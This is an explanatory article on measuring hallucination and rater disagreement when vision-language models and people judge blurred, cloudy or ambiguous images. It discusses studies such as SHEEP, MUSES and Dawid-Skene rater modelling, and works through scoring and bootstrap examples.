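Cloudy water hides some objects more than others. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026) used photos of the same objects in clear and cloudy water. The correct outlines came from the clear photos, and 104 volunteers outlined the objects in photos with three levels of cloudiness. Some objects stayed recognisable in much cloudier water than others, and volunteers were more likely to mark those that were bright or close to the camera. An even blur affects near and far objects alike, so it would probably hide different objects than cloudy water does.

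If the unclear photos are real, an evaluator can collect more evidence about the scene. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, did this for 2,500 photos taken from a car, most of them at night or in fog, rain or snow. Raters first labelled each photo from the image alone, then revised their labels using enhanced copies, neighbouring video frames, readings from other sensors and pictures of the same place in clear weather. This increased the labelled area by 10.3%, to 78.5% of all pixels, and the number of separate objects by about half. Labelling took 11,827 hours, or more than four and a half hours per photo, though outlining everything in a street takes far longer than checking one sentence. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) also uses daytime views to label night photos.

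A photographer can also stage the scene. In *VB*, Tripathi (2026) photographed 100 scenes twice, making one physical change between photos, such as moving a laundry basket into the frame. The right answer to "Is the laundry basket visible in this photo?" changes with the photo, so a model can't get both right by always giving the same answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about the first photo in 75 scenes and about both photos in 60. The main scores use answers fixed by the design of each scene. The design settles whether the basket is visible, but independent raters might disagree with the intended answer to a question such as whether a sign is readable.

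### Does the unclear image support a true claim?

If a model reports a bicycle in a badly blurred copy of a picture and the clear original shows one, the model is right about the scene but may have guessed.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of RePOPE, the relabelled version of POPE, in seven steps, until nobody could make out object outlines. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and 93.3% of those were correct.

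Zhou and colleagues conclude that tests give credit for answers that don't depend on the missing detail. The pattern on RePOPE may have a simple explanation. About 57% of its labels are "no", so a model that answered "no" whenever it couldn't make out the picture would score about 57%. Its unchanged answers would be those that were "no" from the start, and most of these would be right because the model had originally seen a clear photo. In that case, the 93.3% figure would be little evidence of guessing from familiar associations, and it wouldn't show that the model saw anything through the blur either.

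A useful control is to replace the picture with a black one, as *Seeing without Looking* (2026) does. If a model is no more accurate with blurred photos than with black ones, its accuracy on the blurred photos isn't evidence that it can detect the object.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gradually blur medical images or add noise to them until they are black. They start with images that a model judged correctly and confidently, then find the first step at which its share of correct, confident answers is no higher than if it always chose the most common answer. At that step, the medical model MedGemma could answer "I don't know", but it still gave a definite answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

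Hao and Floresca warn that this step doesn't show that the visual evidence has disappeared. A doctor might still read some of the images, and might have given up on others much earlier. Starting only with correct answers also misses some of the effects of damage, because strong damage can push some wrong answers towards the right one. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) interprets this as instability, since the same damage harms right answers more.

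Evaluators need two labels for each unclear image, one for whether the AI model's claim is true and one for whether the image supports it. They can get the first by checking the clear original, and the second by asking people who see only the unclear copy.

The choice of label can change a score considerably. Brödermann and colleagues tested a program that used only the camera image. It scored 58.0 out of 100 against the labels that raters made from the photo alone, but 46.9 against those they made with the extra evidence. Part of the drop probably comes from objects that people couldn't identify from the photo either. Penalizing a program for missing these objects is reasonable for a self-driving car, which could hit a pedestrian its camera can't see, but it would be a poor way to measure whether a caption goes beyond its image.

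People who judge whether an image supports a statement also shouldn't see the clear version first. In the underwater study, volunteers who began with a clear image later outlined objects in the cloudiest images more accurately, and agreed more with each other, than those who began with the cloudiest. The first group had learned what kinds of object to expect, and some had seen the same scene. This knowledge helps an evaluator identify what is in the water, but it can make an image seem to support more than it does.

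### Clearer questions

Even in clear water, the volunteers disagreed about what to mark. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had not described the objects to them, to avoid influencing their answers. Of the 79 people who labelled a clear image, 12 outlined the LEGO baseboard under the objects, and three of these also outlined the rim of the tub. One person marked only the largest rock.

A written rule takes little effort and would prevent most of these differences. Under Tripathi's instructions, for instance, frosted glass blocks a view but clear glass doesn't. Rules don't cover everything, though. The SHEEP raters often disagreed even with detailed guidelines, a training session and a shared list of answers to common questions.

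Asking about one claim at a time also helps. "A red bicycle leans against the fence beside a dog" contains several claims, and a rater who doubts only the colour has to reject the whole sentence or accept the colour too. Saito and colleagues concentrate on whole sentences, however, partly because they consider it more subjective to have raters highlight the exact words. SHEEP supports this view. For answers that a model had preselected, the average overlap between two raters' highlights was 0.42, where 1 means identical.

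An evaluator can avoid both problems by splitting the sentence into separate claims before anyone judges it. But the evaluator then has to pay for more judgements, and some claims make no sense without the sentences around them.

Raters can then answer separate questions about each claim. For the bicycle, the evaluator might ask "Can you see anything behind the fence?", "Is it a bicycle?" and "How sure are you?" From the answers, the evaluator could distinguish raters who can't make out the object from those who don't know whether it counts as a bicycle. Tripathi has models give a reason when they can't decide, such as an obstacle, poor light or something outside the frame. Human raters could use the same list, so the evaluator would know whether to move the obstacle, turn on a light or point the camera elsewhere.

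Confidence ratings are of limited use for identifying accurate judgements. The underwater volunteers rated their confidence in every outline from 0 to 100%. In clear and moderately cloudy water, confidence was weakly related to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the cloudiest water, there was essentially no relationship (−0.01). The volunteers who began with the cloudiest images were the most confident about them, at around 55% compared with 30% for the others, even though they did worse than those who had begun with clear images.

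Discarding each person's low-confidence outlines didn't improve the results at any cut-off. The share of people who marked the same spot was a much better guide, although the best cut-off for that share changed with the cloudiness. Evaluators should therefore be careful about dropping a judgement because the rater was unsure or trusting one because the rater was certain.

The scoring can also discourage honest reports of confidence. Tripathi scores a correct answer at the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer at 0, and a declined question at 0.25. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" with a stated confidence of 1 would score 0.5 on average, and expressing doubt would lower that score. Human raters paid by the same rule would also have an incentive to overstate their confidence.

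These results don't show whether raters should have an "unsure" option. An evaluator could find out by blurring photos with known contents, then randomly giving half the raters an "unsure" button and making the other half choose. If the raters who have to choose do no better than chance on the photos that the others often mark "unsure", the button mostly removes guesses. If they do much better than chance, dropping the "unsure" answers would throw away information.

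Zoom and contrast controls address the simpler problem of a rater not looking closely enough. Volunteers working on underwater images could adjust zoom, brightness and contrast, but they used none of these controls in about a quarter of submissions. Adjusting the image made less difference as the water got cloudier, although it slightly improved the best results. The volunteers chose how much to use the controls, so even the benefit in clearer water may partly be because more careful people used them more. Spending longer on an image didn't always help either, and people who worked at a medium speed did best.

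### Judging the image before the claim

People accept a proposed label more readily when it is shown to them, so evaluators can ask "What is behind the fence?" before showing the model's sentence. The rater answers, reads the sentence and answers again, and the evaluator keeps both answers. If a rater changes from "nothing" to "a bicycle", someone else can check whether the picture shows a wheel the rater missed.

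This method takes two judgements per claim. The question also implies that something is there, so the evaluator should ask about some empty places too. The method is impractical for long captions because raters can't list everything a model might mention. The case for it rests on experiments with image labels, so its benefit for caption grading is uncertain.

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an alternative that leaves the model's proposal visible. Participants check boxes that a model has drawn around objects, and a randomly chosen group sees red borders where the model is unsure of the position and blue borders where it is confident. This could direct people's attention to the right places, but only if the model is unsure about the positions it gets wrong. Image classifiers often agree with one another on pictures that people disagree about, so a blue border could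 also make a reviewer check an unclear object less carefully.

Hiding which model wrote an answer takes almost no effort, and Garg and colleagues did it when they graded product descriptions. The wording may still reveal the model. Mickus and colleagues trained a simple program to tell from an answer's wording whether a person or one of five models had written it. For English answers, its F1 was 0.88 for Qwen3-VL and 0.86 for Gemma 3, but only 0.43 for InternVL3. A rater who has read hundreds of answers might also come to recognise a model's style. Showing raters short claims in a standard wording would reveal less about which model wrote them.

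### Adding known cases and extra raters

An evaluator can also mix in claims that are known to be true or false. The share of each kind that a rater accepts shows whether the rater has a low threshold like Ana's or a high one like Ben's. It also gives the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct an error rate.

A handful of known cases is not enough to measure how often a rater catches false claims. A rater who catches 60% of them in the long run could easily catch from 8 to 16 out of 20. Out of 100, the range would be about 50 to 70. A SHEEP rater judged about 1,250 answers, so adding 100 claims known to be true and 100 known to be false would increase the work by 16%.

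Cases with known answers have to be as difficult as the real ones, so realistically blurred copies of clear photos are better than sharp photos paired with obvious mistakes. Raters shouldn't learn the right answer after each known case, because feedback about how common mistakes are can shift their thresholds for calling something a mistake.

Extra raters are most useful where the first few disagree. The agreement score for SHEEP's randomly chosen answers implies that about 44% of three-person votes on whether an answer contained a hallucination were split two to one. For 1,000 such answers, adding two raters only to the split votes would take about 880 more judgements, while adding two to every vote would take 2,000. Both methods would give the same majority labels, because three matching votes are already a majority of five.

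The vote shares would differ, however, because an answer with a three-to-none vote would look unanimous even though two more raters might have disagreed. An evaluator who wants to report how divided raters are should therefore also add raters to a random sample of the unanimous answers.

Adding raters also doesn't help with objects that everyone misses. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues combined all the outlines, the volunteers had together found every object in the clear images and a surprising number in the cloudiest ones. But almost everyone missed some of the same objects in the upper half of the cloudy images, so combining the outlines couldn't recover them. When objects are that unclear, the money is better spent on another photo than on more raters.

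### SHEEP's deliberate mistakes

Mickus and colleagues had people write answers with known mistakes. They wanted a test for hallucination detectors that didn't depend on particular models, so it wouldn't become outdated when those models did.

They took photos and questions from two collections that are meant to be difficult. HaloQuest includes questions with false premises, and VISaGE shows unusual things such as three-legged cats. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions in Chinese, English, French and Italian. SHEEP contains 5,000 answers in each language, chosen or written in three ways:

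- **Random:** 2,300 model answers, with 460 from each model.
- **Model-selected:** 2,300 model answers that Gemma 3 helped to choose. It guessed what kind of mistake each answer contained, and the researchers used its guesses to include more of the rarer kinds, such as misread text and miscounting.
- **Human-written:** 400 answers that imitate a model but contain a deliberate mistake.

For the human-written part, writers in each language produced 100 answers. The researchers machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations where necessary, so the 1,600 human-written samples come from only 400 originals. Writers aimed for equal numbers of inventions, wrong descriptions, misread texts and miscounts. A rater had to be able to find each mistake from the image, without searching online.

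Three people then rated each answer. Their instructions said that a language model had written all of the answers. They agreed most on the human-written ones:

| | Random | Model-selected | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 9,200 | 9,200 | 1,600 |
| Alpha for whether there is a hallucination | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pairs of raters who disagree about this | 30% | 27% | 22% |
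| Alpha for the kind of mistake, when all three saw one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

### Is a test with more agreement better or just easier?

Much of the higher agreement could come from putting a mistake in every human-written answer. If each rater independently caught 88% of these mistakes, two raters would disagree 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.58 with the version of the measure that SHEEP uses. This is close to the observed 0.57 and doesn't require assuming that the raters understood the task better or looked more carefully.

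The writing rules also exclude the cases that are hardest to decide, because they require mistakes that raters can discover. For example, a writer couldn't use a false claim that a blurred patch is a bicycle.

Mickus and colleagues argue that the increase in agreement is within the range of differences between models and languages. The increase is indeed smaller than the gap between models, since alpha ranged from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL's answers to 0.50 for Gemma 3's. But the alpha of 0.57 for human-written answers is higher than for any of the five models or four languages, so human-written answers do seem easier to judge than the models' answers.

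The human-written answers were also easier for an automatic grader. Gemma 3 identified the kind of mistake, or its absence, in 66% of the human-written answers and in 46% to 57% of the randomly chosen answers from each model. A detector that uses LLaVA-NeXT's internal signals did poorly on both, with an F1 of about 0.20.

An easier test can still rank graders correctly. Mickus and colleagues compared ten graders in four languages and checked whether those that did well on human-written answers also did well on each model's answers. The correlations were 0.92 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.87 for MiniCPM-V 4.5, 0.80 for Gemma 3, 0.77 for InternVL3 and 0.71 for Qwen3-VL. Most are as high as the correlations between graders' performance on one model's answers and on another's, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.83.

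Qwen3-VL is the exception, because answers from Gemma 3 and MiniCPM-V 4.5 both predicted the graders' results on it better (0.77) than human-written answers did. Raters also disagreed most about Qwen3-VL's answers, so the human-written mistakes worked least well as a substitute where judgement was hardest. The ten graders ranged from 2 to 38 billion parameters. Large graders may beat small ones on almost any test, so these correlations don't show that SHEEP can separate two graders of similar ability.

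Saito and colleagues are more sceptical of artificial mistakes, which they think may be unsuitable for studying the variety of errors that models make. Their results suggest that newer models' mistakes can be much harder to find. When GPT-5 graded captions, the chance that it scored a correct sentence above an incorrect one was 85% for ShareGPT's captioner, a 2023 model, but only 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, where guessing would give 50%. Artificial mistakes may be more like the older model's.

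SHEEP is therefore most useful as a minimum standard, because a grader that misses discoverable mistakes in ordinary photos is unlikely to catch subtle ones. Its human-written part can't show how often a grader rejects correct answers, because it has no answers deliberately written to be correct. For unclear images, writers could write one true and one false claim about each clear photo, and raters could judge both against a degraded copy. The evaluator would know which claim was true without having to make the false one easy to spot.

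## How can a score account for the uncertainty that remains?

Even with clear originals, written rules and extra raters, careful people will disagree about some photos. Suppose three of five raters see a bicycle in a photo and two don't. The evaluator can keep that split as a soft label, which records the share of raters who saw a bicycle (here 60%) instead of a single yes or no, and score models against it.

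If three of five raters see a bicycle in a photo and two don't, majority vote gives a model 1 point for answering "yes" and 0 for answering "no". Proportional scoring gives 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", the average each answer would get if it were compared with one of the five raters picked at random. "Yes" still scores higher, but by 0.2 points instead of 1. If all five raters had seen a bicycle, the gap would be 1 point under either rule. Proportional scoring therefore gives less weight to photos that raters disagree on, without removing them.

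Scoring each answer by the share of raters who agree with it lowers the highest possible score when raters disagree. On photos where raters split three to two, a model that always sided with the majority would get only 60%, so the evaluator should publish the highest possible score next to the results.

### What does the 60% mean?

When 60% of raters answer "yes," the right score depends on why they disagree. If the photo shows only a faint curve that might be a wheel, 60% is the share of raters who thought it was a wheel, not the probability that a bicycle was there. If the question is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, both answers deserve some credit until the evaluator writes a rule. If the bicycle is in plain view and two raters missed it because they were in a hurry, "yes" deserves full credit.

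With only five votes, the share of "yes" answers among all similar raters could also be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

An evaluator can try to use the votes alone to identify raters who are careless or have unusual thresholds. Dawid and Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. It assumes that every photo has one correct answer, which nobody can see, and that each rater has a fixed chance of making each kind of mistake.

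Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cleo, each check the same 400 blurred photos for a bicycle.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Photos | Majority | Chance of a bicycle, first update | Chance of a bicycle, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 103 | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 13 | Yes | 66% | 42% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 72 | Yes | 94% | 95% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 12 | Yes | 94% | 95% |
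| Yes | No | No | 72 | No | 6% | 5% |
| No | Yes | No | 12 | No | 6% | 5% |
| No | No | Yes | 13 | No | 34% | 58% |
| No | No | No | 103 | No | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The method starts by assuming that the majority is always right, so 200 photos show a bicycle and 200 don't. It then repeats two steps.

First, it estimates each rater's error pattern. Ana said "yes" to 188 of the 200 photos presumed to show bicycles (94%) and to 72 of the 200 others (36%). Ben's rates are 64% and 6%, and Cleo's are 93.5% and 6.5%.

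Second, it uses these figures to update the chance of a bicycle in each photo. For the 13 photos where only Cleo said "no", it compares two explanations:

- **Bicycle:** 0.5 × 0.94 × 0.64 × 0.065 = 0.0196
- **No bicycle:** 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.06 × 0.935 = 0.0101

The 0.5 is the share of photos with a bicycle, and the other numbers are the chances of Ana's "yes", Ben's "yes" and Cleo's "no". Given these three answers, the chance that the photo shows a bicycle is 0.0196 ÷ (0.0196 + 0.0101), or 66%.

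In the next round, each of these photos counts as 0.66 of a bicycle photo and 0.34 of an empty one when the method re-estimates the raters' error patterns. It then uses those patterns to recalculate the chance that each photo shows a bicycle, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. For these 13 photos, the chance falls below 50% at the sixth update and settles at 42%, so the method finally gives slightly more weight to Cleo's "no" than to the other two raters' "yes".

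It can do this without an answer key by using how often each pair of raters agrees. Ana and Ben agree on only 58% of the photos, but each of them agrees with Cleo on 72.5%. The best explanation is that Cleo is usually right and the other two make different mistakes. In the final estimates, Cleo reports a bicycle in 95% of the photos that have one and 5% of those that don't, compared with 90% and 40% for Ana and 60% and 10% for Ben.

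### Using the estimates to score models

An evaluator can turn each final chance into a verdict, or keep it as partial credit. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, chose partial credit. Their raters judge whether a system's output is correct, and the method estimates the chance of each level of correctness:

credit for an output = sum over levels of (chance of that level × points for that level)

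If an incorrect output earns 0 points, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1, then an output with a 20% chance of being incorrect, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 50% chance of being correct gets 0.65 points. A system's score is the average of the points its outputs get.

Bonagiri and colleagues want rankings that stay the same when the raters change. To measure this, they rank the systems using all the raters, rank them again using a random subset, and compare the two orders.

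In simulations, researchers knew the true quality of each system and could vary the raters. When 40% of the raters were adversarial, the typical error in a system's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was about 9 points with majority vote, 7 with partial credit and 6 with Dawid-Skene verdicts. These figures are square roots of the published mean squared errors. All three methods still put nearly every pair of systems in the right order.

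Partial credit did not always have a lower error than majority vote, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it consistently does. With three ratings per output, as in SHEEP, the typical error was 7.6 points with partial credit, 6.9 with majority vote and 6.0 with Dawid-Skene verdicts. A likely reason is that partial credit assumes the same mix of good and bad outputs for every system, which pulls strong and weak systems towards the average when there are few ratings. Partial credit was also no more stable than Dawid-Skene verdicts at any of the four numbers of ratings they tried.

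The results on real data are mixed too, and all four datasets contain text, not images.

| | Systems | Raters | Unanimous outputs | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene verdicts | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
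| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

The last three columns show how much a system's rank typically moved when the raters changed, so lower is better. Partial credit made the ranking more stable on MT-Bench, where raters often disagreed and each answer had about seven ratings, but all three methods gave the same ranking when they used all the raters. On MSLR, with two raters and 39 summaries, partial credit made the ranking less stable.

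Stability is also not the same as accuracy. An evaluator who ranked models alphabetically would get the same order with any set of raters.

### What if the same blur misleads everyone?

Dawid-Skene assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed, so Ana's mistake on a photo should not change the chance that Cleo makes one too. Bonagiri and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their method, and it is likely to fail on unclear images.

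Suppose that 30 of the 103 photos in which everyone saw a bicycle show bins that look like bicycles when blurred. The votes are the same as before, so the method still gives each photo a 99.6% chance of showing a bicycle. A model that says "yes" to all 103 gets credit for about 102.6, although it is right about only 73. A model that correctly says "no" to the bins loses almost 30 points. Adding more raters who see the same blurred copies would only raise the estimated chance that each photo shows a bicycle.

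With three raters, the evaluator can't even detect the problem from the votes. The counts in the table's eight rows have to add up to 400, so only seven of them are free to vary. The method also has seven unknowns, the share of bicycles and two rates for each rater, so it can usually fit the votes perfectly whether or not the raters' mistakes are independent. Five raters give 31 free counts and 11 unknowns, so the evaluator can check whether unanimous votes are more common than the method predicts. But that still wouldn't show which unanimous votes are wrong.

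Dermatology provides some evidence that experts and AI models make mistakes on the same images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* describes skin images that image classifiers consistently got wrong. Dermatologists also did worse on these images, with a kappa of 0.08 for agreement with the labels, compared with 0.61 on a control set. If their mistakes were independent of the classifiers' mistakes, they would have done equally well on both sets. Image quality explained only part of the difficulty.

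The assumption of one correct answer can also fail. If Ben counts teddy bears as bears and the other two don't, the method treats his "yes" answers to teddy bears as false alarms. It then gives less weight to his "yes" on a blurred photo of a real bear, even though he may judge blurred photos as well as anyone.

These estimates are more useful for finding raters who are careless or have unusual thresholds. The evaluator still needs some photos with known contents to check whether raters are right about unclear photos.

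### Treating the label itself as uncertain

Dawid-Skene produces one probability per photo, so each model gets one score. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) instead calculate many scores for the same model, each based on a different set of labels that the raters' answers could support.

Annotation uncertainty comes from having few or unreliable raters, while inherent uncertainty comes from the case itself. For the bicycle photo, suppose every possible share of "yes" answers among all similar raters is equally likely before the vote. A vote of three to two then gives a 66% chance that most of those raters would say "yes", and a vote of 60 to 40 raises the chance to about 98%. The larger vote removes most of the annotation uncertainty, but 40% of the raters still disagree.

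Stutz and colleagues tested image classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had looked at each case and listed the conditions they thought possible, with the likeliest first. The procedure has four steps:

1. A statistical model turns the dermatologists' lists into a range of plausible probabilities for the conditions.
2. A program draws one set of probabilities from that range and takes the likeliest condition as the correct answer.
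3. It checks whether that condition is among the classifier's top three.
4. It repeats the draw 1,000 times, which gives a distribution of accuracies instead of one figure.

In one case, six dermatologists disagreed mainly about whether a spot was a hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma. One classifier listed hemangioma in its top three but not melanoma, and was right in 70% of the draws. Another listed both and was right in all of them. With a different statistical model for combining the dermatologists' lists, the figures fell to 52% and 99%. The first classifier's score on this case therefore depended a lot on how the researchers combined the lists.

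At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty about which condition should count as correct. A classifier's accuracy over the whole test could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. Scoring against a single fixed answer usually gave a higher accuracy than the average over the draws. When Stutz and colleagues also required the classifiers to get the second and third most likely conditions right, accuracy fell sharply and the order of the classifiers changed.

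The width of these distributions depends on how much the evaluator trusts the raters. Stutz and colleagues include a setting for this trust and report results for a range of values, because nobody knows the right one. They also discussed some of the least certain cases with two other dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. The check was informal, but it suggests that more raters would not have settled most of those cases.

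A distribution like this can still be too narrow if raters share mistakes. The earlier model A's error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 20% because raters left 80 of its 1,000 claims undecided. If an evaluator simulates each of those 80 claims as a separate coin toss, 95% of the simulated error rates will fall between about 15.1% and 16.9%. This range is narrow because separate coin tosses mostly cancel out. Raters' mistakes may not, since the same kind of blur can mislead people in the same direction on all 80 claims.

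### When models give probabilities

Soft labels also affect how evaluators judge a model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Developers often adjust calibration with temperature scaling, which uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show how majority labels can make this adjustment harmful. They built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of items and a third group on which 70% of raters would choose one label and 30% another. The majority label for the third group is always the one that 70% would choose, so a model adjusted to majority labels learns to be almost certain of it. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% against majority labels,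 but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against individual raters' labels.

Their best method, which used the raters' full split, cut the second kind of error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling on four real collections of images and text. They had to simulate the raters' disagreement for two of the four, both collections of skin images. They also found that one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as the full split for setting the temperature, because single votes average out over many items. An evaluator who only needs an average can therefore collect one vote on each of many photos, though that wouldn't show which photos divide people.

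There is a similar result for prediction sets, lists of answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) used majority labels to choose the length of lists of possible skin conditions. The lists were designed to contain the right condition 72% of the time, but they fell about 10% short on average.

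Tao and colleagues call a randomly chosen rater's label the "true label". That makes sense for the teddy bear, where the right label depends only on how people use the word. It makes less sense for the smear, where a model might pick up a detail that people miss. If the model then correctly gives the bicycle a 99% chance, this measure counts it as overconfident because only 60% of raters agree.

### Keeping disagreement within a sentence

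*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used graded labels for text about images. Twenty-seven teams built systems to find the hallucinated parts of answers in the SHEEP dataset. Each character's label is the fraction of the three raters who highlighted it (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1), and each system gives its own probability for every character.

One of the main scores is a rank correlation, which is higher when a system gives higher probabilities to the text that more raters marked. The best systems averaged 0.58 across the four languages, where 1 means the order matches perfectly. Because a rank correlation depends only on order, a system that gave 1%, 2% and 3% to characters marked by one, two and three raters would get a perfect score. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a system's confidence is well calibrated, although Vázquez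 and colleagues say that it rewards this.

Another score, the overlap between the marked passages, ignores the grades and counts a character as hallucinated if even one rater marked it. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters in the training data were marked by only one of the three raters, so most of the text that a system has to find is text that the other two left unmarked.

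A label of 1/3 can have causes other than an unclear image. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model says in French that a black sheep is grazing. All three raters marked this as an invention, but one highlighted the whole answer, another two long passages and the third four short ones. As a result, much of the text has a label of 1/3 or 2/3, even though all three agreed that the answer was wrong. Ehsan and colleagues found other disagreements over statements that were correct but hard to verify from the picture, such as claims about where it was taken.

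Ehsan and colleagues, who had five models mark the answers, say that disagreement among the models tracks disagreement among people. The average number of people who had marked a character rose from 0.11 when no model marked it to 2.07 when all five did. But any set of reasonably good detectors would produce a similar rise, because people and models both tend to mark clear mistakes. The rise doesn't show that the models disagree on the same doubtful cases as people do.

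### Reporting results by agreement level

An evaluator can sort the photos by how the raters voted and give a separate result for each group instead of one overall number, as Elangovan and colleagues did with chest X-rays. For each group, the evaluator should publish the number of photos, the share of "yes" labels and each model's accuracy.

The coin model that Elangovan and colleagues use gives a benchmark for each group of photos. It sets another rater's expected accuracy at p, the share of raters who sided with the majority. With N photos, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). For 120 photos on which raters split three to two, the expected accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. An accuracy of 65% in this group therefore does not show that an AI model is better than a typical rater.

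They also warn against counting a single label, including an adjudicator's, as full agreement. If only one person judged a photo, agreement is unknown.

### How much would the result change with other photos and raters?

A difference between two models' scores may depend on which photos happened to be in the test. To check this, evaluators often use a method called the bootstrap. They draw a new test of the same size from the existing photos, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the scores. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

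Vázquez and colleagues did this for their competition, with 25,000 draws per ranking, but they redrew only the answers and kept the same raters' marks. The system that came first in English had an average rank of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1st to 10th. Bonagiri and colleagues redrew outputs to get an interval for each score, and separately left out raters to test the ranking.

To include both sources of uncertainty in one interval, an evaluator can redraw both at once:

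1. Draw as many photos as the test contains, with repeats.
2. Draw as many raters as there are, with repeats, and keep all of each person's answers together.
3. Score both models on the same photos and raters, and record the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping each person's answers together matters because a person's threshold for saying "yes" carries over from photo to photo. If a draw includes Ana twice, her threshold affects every photo. Redrawing the votes separately for each photo, an option Stutz, Roy and colleagues mention, would let those effects cancel out. Scoring both models on the same draw also matters, because hard photos lower both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score alone.

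Redrawing can't produce opinions that nobody gave. A photo with five "yes" votes stays unanimous in every draw, even if a sixth rater would have said "no".

### A worked report for two models

Suppose the same five raters judge whether each of 1,000 photos contains a bicycle, and the bold model and the cautious model answer the same question.

| Vote | Photos | Bold model sides with majority | Cautious model sides with majority | Only the bold model does | Only the cautious model does |
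|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 700 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 15 | 30 |
| Four to one | 180 | 78.9% | 76.7% | 22 | 18 |
| Three to two | 120 | 70.8% | 50.0% | 45 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 88.2% | 86.8% | 82 | 68 |

The bold model leads by 1.4 points under majority vote. Under proportional scoring, its extra successes on the narrow votes count for only 0.2 points each, and the cautious model leads by 84.9% to 84.1%. The highest possible score is 91.6%.

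Neither lead is reliable. Redrawing only the photos gives a 95% interval for the bold model's lead of −1.0 to +3.8 points by majority vote and −2.3 to +0.8 under proportional scoring. (These intervals use a normal approximation instead of actual draws.)

The raters add to this uncertainty. Suppose the bold model's lead is +2.0, +0.6, −0.8, −2.0 and −3.6 points when measured against each of the five raters alone. Redrawing both photos and raters then widens the proportional interval, which now runs from −3.2 to +1.7 points. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because five people are a small sample of possible raters.

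The result is clearer on the unanimous photos, where the cautious model leads by 2.1 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.0 that accounts for the choice of photos. On the photos that split raters three to two, the bold model matches the majority more often than the 60% expected of another rater. It may detect faint details well, or it may just guess as people do.

The report should also list photos that raters couldn't judge. Suppose most raters answered "can't tell" on another 40 photos. The bold model said "yes" to 30 of them where the cautious model said "no", and the two models gave the same answer on the other ten. If the evaluator scores these photos by what was really there, the bold model's proportional lead over all 1,040 could be anywhere from −3.6 to +2.2 points. The choice of photos and raters adds further uncertainty.

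The evaluator can therefore report that the cautious model did better on photos where people agreed, but not which model makes fewer mistakes overall. The best photos to investigate further are the 30 that raters couldn't judge and the 65 on which raters split three to two and the models gave different answers. Getting clearer copies of those 95 photos would help more in comparing the two models than collecting another five votes on each of the 1,000.
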